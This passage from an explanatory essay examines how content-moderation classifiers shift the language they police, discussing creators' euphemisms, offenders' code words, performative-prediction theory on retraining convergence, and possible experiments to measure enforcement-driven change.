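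Suppose a group that posts insults switches to a new word five days after the classifier learns the old one, and engineers need 60 days to teach it each new word. The classifier then misses the group's posts for 60 days out of every 65, or 92 per cent of the time. Halving the delay to 30 days only reduces this to 86 per cent, whereas it halved the errors when new slurs appeared at a fixed rate. The group also uses about ten new words a year instead of five or six. Cutting the delay to one day would help much more. The classifier would miss the posts 17 per cent of the time, and the group would need about 61 new words a year, which its own readers might struggle to follow.

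### Two reasons to change words

Some people change their words or images because they want to break a rule. Meta's *Measures We've Put in Place to Fight Child Exploitation* (2026) describes advertisers whose ads look harmless but direct people to illegal material elsewhere. Others follow the rules but change their words because the software might wrongly flag them.

Hindustan Times reported in August 2026 on Tanaya Narendra, an embryologist and one of India's best-known sexual health educators. Two years earlier, Meta had told her that it would stop recommending her account to people who didn't follow it. It had also flagged several of her videos as sexual, although she describes them as "literal medical information". She didn't want to spend time on appeals, so she replaced the names of body parts with playful, invented ones. She dislikes this because, as a doctor, she encourages people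 to use the correct words without shame.

Other creators in the same article responded by publishing less. The comedian Danish Sait filmed an episode of his YouTube series in a gun shop but never uploaded it, because friends and colleagues warned him that he could lose the channel over it. Srishti Garg deleted a parody after the platform flagged it for a rude word. Such decisions leave gaps in the data, because a platform can't learn that it would have misjudged Sait's episode if he never posts it. Similarly, a court can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

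These individual cases don't show how common the behaviour is. Creators may also be mistaken about what the software would flag, since platforms don't publish a list of acceptable words. Some of their caution has other causes. For example, Arpit Sharma, who makes political videos, worries about an Indian law that lets the government order platforms to block content.

A classifier that catches more violations gives offenders more reason to change their words, but one that stops flagging medical videos gives Narendra less reason to change hers, so it could reduce the number of unfamiliar words. If moderators label her invented words as sexual content, the next version of the classifier will flag them, and she will have to find others.

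### A model that shifts its own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this feedback a mathematical form. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. This can happen without anyone trying to outwit the software. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest road to so many drivers that the road becomes congested.

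Let θ be the model's weights, and D(θ) the distribution of cases that appears once people respond to that model. Each retraining chooses the weights that work best on the cases produced under the previous model:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average penalty on D(θₜ)

A model is at a stable point if retraining it returns the same weights. It is then the best model for the data it helps to create.

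Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a single stable point if three quantities have the right relationship. The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the weights. The strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the penalty. A high γ means that the penalty rises steeply away from the best weights, so a small change in the data can't move them far. The smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the penalty changes when the weights or the data change. Retraining converges if

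ε < γ/β.

Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than one.

An example from their proof, applied here to moderation, has only one variable. Suppose a platform predicts the number of substitute words per 1,000 posts, θ, and enforces its rules more strictly when the prediction is higher. People use one substitute per 1,000 posts anyway, plus ε more for each one the platform predicts, so the actual number is 1 + εθ. If the penalty is the squared error, γ and β are equal and the condition is ε < 1. Retraining sets the next prediction to the number just observed.

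| Round | Predicted, ε = 0.5 | Actual, ε = 0.5 | Predicted, ε = 1.5 | Actual, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 4.75 | 8.13 |
| 5 | 1.88 | 1.94 | 8.13 | 13.19 |

When ε is 0.5, the prediction approaches 2, which is stable because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. When ε is 1.5, the error grows by half each round.

Both platforms in the table measure the actual number perfectly, as they could with unlimited data, so a larger sample would not help the second one. Perdomo and colleagues also studied retraining on limited samples and found that larger samples bring the model closer to the stable point, but the guarantee still requires a weak response, with ε below half of γ/β.

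*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* notes that even when retraining converges, it does so more slowly as the response approaches the limit. In the one-variable example, the distance from the stable point halves every round if ε is 0.5, but takes about 14 rounds to halve if ε is 0.95. In the second case, a platform that retrained monthly would need more than a year to halve the distance.

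### How far the theorem applies

A response above the limit doesn't always prevent convergence. If people could never use more than 100 substitutes per 1,000 posts, the prediction in the second example would reach 100 at the tenth retraining and stay there. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated loan applicants, using real financial records and a formula for how applicants adjust their financial details to get a better score. In a version with two adjustable details, retraining converged when ε was 25, although the theorem guaranteed convergence only below about 0.03. When ε was 100, it oscillated.

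The theorem also doesn't apply directly to large neural networks, because their penalties are generally not strongly convex. Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to settle no matter how weakly people respond. So the mathematics shows that a cycle is possible, but not whether a particular platform is in one.

When people respond abruptly to a model, there may be no stable point. Suppose harassers use a code word that also has innocent uses. If the platform removes posts containing the word, the harassers abandon it, and the newest posts containing it are all innocent. A model trained on those posts allows the word, the harassers return to it, and the next retraining bans it again. With an archive covering both periods, engineers could at least see that the harassers come back. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such abrupt changes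 are common when decisions depend on whether a prediction crosses a threshold, as they do in moderation.

*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) uses a convergence condition for several models deployed at once, which is closer to the case of a creator who posts the same video on several platforms. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports results for retrained language models that resemble those of the earlier theorems. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) discusses smooth but strong responses. Stable points still exist in its setting, but it cites a 2026 proof that finding them is PPAD-hard, meaning that computer scientists know of no efficient general method.

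The basic theory assumes that, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first, so the same model always produces the same data. This assumption fits creators poorly. Narendra changed her vocabulary because of past decisions, and she might keep the new words for years after the platform fixed its classifier. Some researchers have therefore studied versions of the theory in which the response also depends on earlier models.

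### Stable but not good

Suppose 1,000 videos use the correct name of a body part, and 700 of them are pornographic and 300 are medical. A crude classifier that removes every video with the word is right 70 per cent of the time. If educators then replace the word in 270 of the medical videos, only 30 medical videos still use it, and the classifier is right about 96 per cent of the time. Retraining on these videos reinforces the rule, and training on ten times as many in the same proportions would reinforce it further. The system is stable and looks accurate, but people who search for medical information using the correct name find hardly any.

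Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call a prediction self-fulfilling if it helps to make itself true, and self-negating if it helps to make itself false. The prediction about the congested road is self-negating. Narendra's case could be partly self-fulfilling, because when doctors stop using a word, it becomes a better sign of pornography.

A stable point may not have the lowest possible error. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish it from the performative optimum, the model with the lowest error on the data that result from its own use. In their example, a coin's bias depends partly on a known feature, with strength μ, and partly on the prediction, with strength ε. The stable weight on the feature is μ/(1 − ε), but the weight with the lowest squared error is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.3, these weights are about 0.14 and 0.25. The larger weight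 has lower error because it moves the prediction further from 50%, which makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

They also proved that, under suitable conditions, the distance between a stable point and an optimum is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the maximum change in the penalty per unit of change in the data, so the two are close when people respond weakly. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that accurate predictions of social events are always achievable, however the predictions affect the data, but showed that they are often undesirable.

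### Anticipating the response

A platform can try to anticipate people's responses instead of waiting for them. In the one-variable example, a team that knew the formula 1 + 0.5θ could set the prediction to 2 at the start and skip the intermediate errors. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a team with a good enough simulation of people's responses could try many rounds of retraining without exposing anybody to them. But it is hard to know how people will respond, especially to a model the platform has never used.

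Meta's October 2026 announcement describes an AI agent that probes the company's own defences to find new tactics "before they scale". Engineers could then fix the weaknesses or add the agent's examples to the training data. If the agent finds a tactic before offenders use it, this could prevent errors on the first day the tactic appears. Meta gave no results for the agent, such as how many weaknesses it had found or how many of them offenders later tried to exploit.

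The available figures don't fill this gap. NDTV's *Meta Expands AI Fight Against Child Abuse Content Amid Tightened Scrutiny* reported that Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child exploitation content in the first half of 2026, more than 97 per cent of them before anyone reported them. The percentage covers only content that Meta acted on, so it doesn't show how much was missed. The watchdog Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) found more than 300 ads with such imagery that ran that year. It appeared in September, before Meta's announcement, so it can't show whether the new measures work. Engadget's *Meta apps displayed ads that contained AI-generated CSAM* quotes Meta's response to a smaller set of earlier findings, which was that many of those ads predated its newer detection technology. Repeating the investigation would help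 test that explanation.

The same kind of testing could protect people who follow the rules. A platform could test its classifier on medical videos that use ordinary anatomical terms, and correct the classifier if it flagged them. Educators would then have less reason to invent words, if the platform told them about the correction.

If the software judged meaning instead of wording, both groups would have less reason to change their words. Narendra would gain nothing from a euphemism if the software recognised a medical explanation whatever words it used. An offender would have to change what the post does, which is usually harder than changing how it looks. Meta says it now examines where an ad leads as well as what it shows.

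There is some evidence that wider context helps. Meta reported in March that an AI system had recognised a fake shop from the combination of a real company's logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. In broader testing, the system reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7 per cent. The improvement is useful but modest, and Meta measured it itself. The result also doesn't show whether the scammers later adapted. Understanding meaning is still difficult for software, as Kim and colleagues found with new Korean words, though people had not necessarily chosen those words to confuse it.

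### How much change comes from enforcement

Much cultural change has nothing to do with moderation. People didn't coin "long covid" or start using "gammon" as an insult to get past a classifier. Even when people do respond to enforcement, they may protest instead of changing their words. Mothers who objected to Facebook's treatment of breastfeeding photographs did this and got the rule changed.

The size of the problem therefore depends on what share of new misjudged content arose in response to enforcement. Dates alone can't establish that share, because a substitute word that spreads after a platform tightens its rules may have been spreading already or may have come from another platform.

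A platform could get better evidence by introducing a new classifier in a random half of comparable communities and leaving the old one in the rest for a few weeks. Reviewers would then count misjudged posts containing words or images that first appeared after the update. If they found 300 per 100,000 posts in the updated communities and 200 in the others, about a third of these errors in the updated communities would come from people responding to the update. Words can spread from one community to another, which would make the share look too small, so the communities should have few members in common. Delaying protection against serious abuse for the experiment would be unethical, but the platform could use updates it already planned to introduce gradually.

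The reviewers should count missed violations and wrongly flagged harmless posts separately. If most of the response came from offenders, faster retraining would to some extent make words change faster. If it came mainly from people like Narendra, the platform could reduce the response by correcting the original mistakes and telling creators that ordinary words were safe to use.
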